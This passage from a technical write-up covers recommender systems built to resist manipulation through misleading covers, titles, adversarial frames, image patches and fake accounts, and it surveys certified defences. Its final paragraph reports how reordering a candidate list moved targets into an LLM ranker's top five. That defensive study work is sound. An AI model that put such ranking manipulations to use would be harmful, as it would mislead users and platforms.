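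Attackers can also change the pixels of the existing footage. In *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) slightly altered every frame to promote videos in search results. With full access to one search model, they raised the share of target searches in which the altered video came first from 4.9% to 47.8%. Without access to the part that compares videos with text, the share rose only to 8.7%. Re-encoding might destroy such changes, as it did for covers, but EFR's certificate does not protect against them.

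### Weak evidence, later stages and established videos

EFR ignores sound and blurs text, so it may not distinguish between two podcasts on different subjects, and it loses most of the content of a slideshow of written tips. Wang and colleagues suggest a larger γ for videos whose bodies are uninformative. However, if a platform raised γ only for slideshows, creators who rely on misleading titles would have a reason to upload slideshows.

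These experiments also had no second-stage ranker. EFR's guarantee only limits which new videos reach that stage. If the ranker there uses covers and titles without a cap, they can still change the order of the candidates it receives.

Established videos aren't protected either, because their ranker still uses the cover and title. A creator could wait until the platform moves a video to that ranker, or buy fake views to speed up the move, and then change the title. The platform therefore has to decide carefully how many interactions a video needs, and from which accounts, to count as established.

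All the results come from past data, and the MicroLens data uses comments as a proxy for views. Covers and titles probably influenced what those users watched. Offline tests also can't show how creators would adapt once covers and titles mattered less, so a platform would need a live trial to find out whether the gain in recall lasts.

### Product images and articles

The same cap works in any recommender that scores items by inner product. In VBPR, for example, a platform could rescale the picture's vector EΦ(x) to a length of at most γ. The picture could then change the product's score for a user by at most γ times the length of that user's visual vector. But a small cap would leave almost nothing to rank cold products by, so the platform would need other evidence that sellers can't easily change, such as verified specifications or its own photographs.

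Another option is to limit how much each part of a picture can affect the score. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) found in *PatchGuard* that altering a patch of 3% of the pixels made a standard network misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet photographs. Their defence uses networks whose local features each depend on a small square of the picture, so a patch can affect only a few of them. If a recommender averaged such features and each had a length of at most 1, a patch affecting 5% of them could move the average by at most 0.1. That limit could be tight enough for a small sticker, but a picture of jeans pasted over a quarter of the photo could move the average by 0.5, which is too much for a useful guarantee.

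For articles, the natural split is between the headline and the text. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Clicks can be Cheating*, tested this split on a Norwegian news data set and a similar split on TikTok videos. Ignoring headlines and descriptions lowered Recall@20 for news from 0.161 to 0.157, and ignoring captions lowered it for TikTok from 0.0635 to 0.0628. The tests didn't separate out new items, so these drops are consistent with the finding that packaging helps with established videos. Whether the text alone would rank new articles better is still unknown. An author can also edit an article's text almost as easily as its headline, so capping the headline's effect might achieve little.

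The method that the 2020 paper proposes reduces the influence of headlines without limiting it. Its final score has the form

(Y − c) · σ(t)

where Y is a score based on the whole item, c is the user's average score, t is a score based on the headline alone, and σ(t) lies between 0 and 1. This raised Recall@20 to 0.171 for news and 0.068 for TikTok. But Y still depends on the headline, and for any item with Y above c, a more attractive headline still raises the final score.

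### Similar guarantees in other systems

Malware detection has the same problem with unlimited edits, because an attacker can add any amount of harmless content to a program. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) describes two solutions. The first is to use only features that attackers find hard to change, as EFR does at γ = 0. The paper rules this out for malware because attackers can alter almost every feature. The second is to use features that attackers can only increase, with a detector whose malware score never falls when a feature rises. A recommender could similarly ensure that extra hashtags never raise an item's score, but then hashtags from honest uploaders wouldn't raise it either. Such designs can lose accuracy. *More Is Never Less* (2026) cites an earlier malware detector of this type whose detection rate fell by about 13%.

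EFR applies the same cap to every creator, but a cap can also depend on past behaviour. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a recommender that tracks whether each account's ratings have made its predictions better or worse. An account can do no more harm than the good it has already done, plus a small allowance of c/n. An attacker with n fake accounts can therefore do at most c net damage, counting only the immediate effect on predictions. Resnick and Sami also proved that any recommender with such a guarantee must discard some information from honest users, and that no useful one can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts. A platform could adapt the idea by giving a larger γ to creators whose titles have proved accurate.

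A design can also remove one route to promotion completely. Some recommenders give a language model a list of candidates to rank, and the order of the list affects the result. Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, tried 50 orders for each target that the user had not chosen. This moved 12% of film targets into the top five from outside it, and 57% of book targets for one model. A model designed to ignore the order reduced the rate to zero for both, although NDCG@10 for films fell from 0.829 to 0.784. For fashion products the rate was still 0.3%, so the software evidently didn't ignore the order perfectly, possibly because of rounding errors. A ranker whose design comes with a proof is therefore still worth testing with attacks, because the proof covers the software only if the software matches the design.
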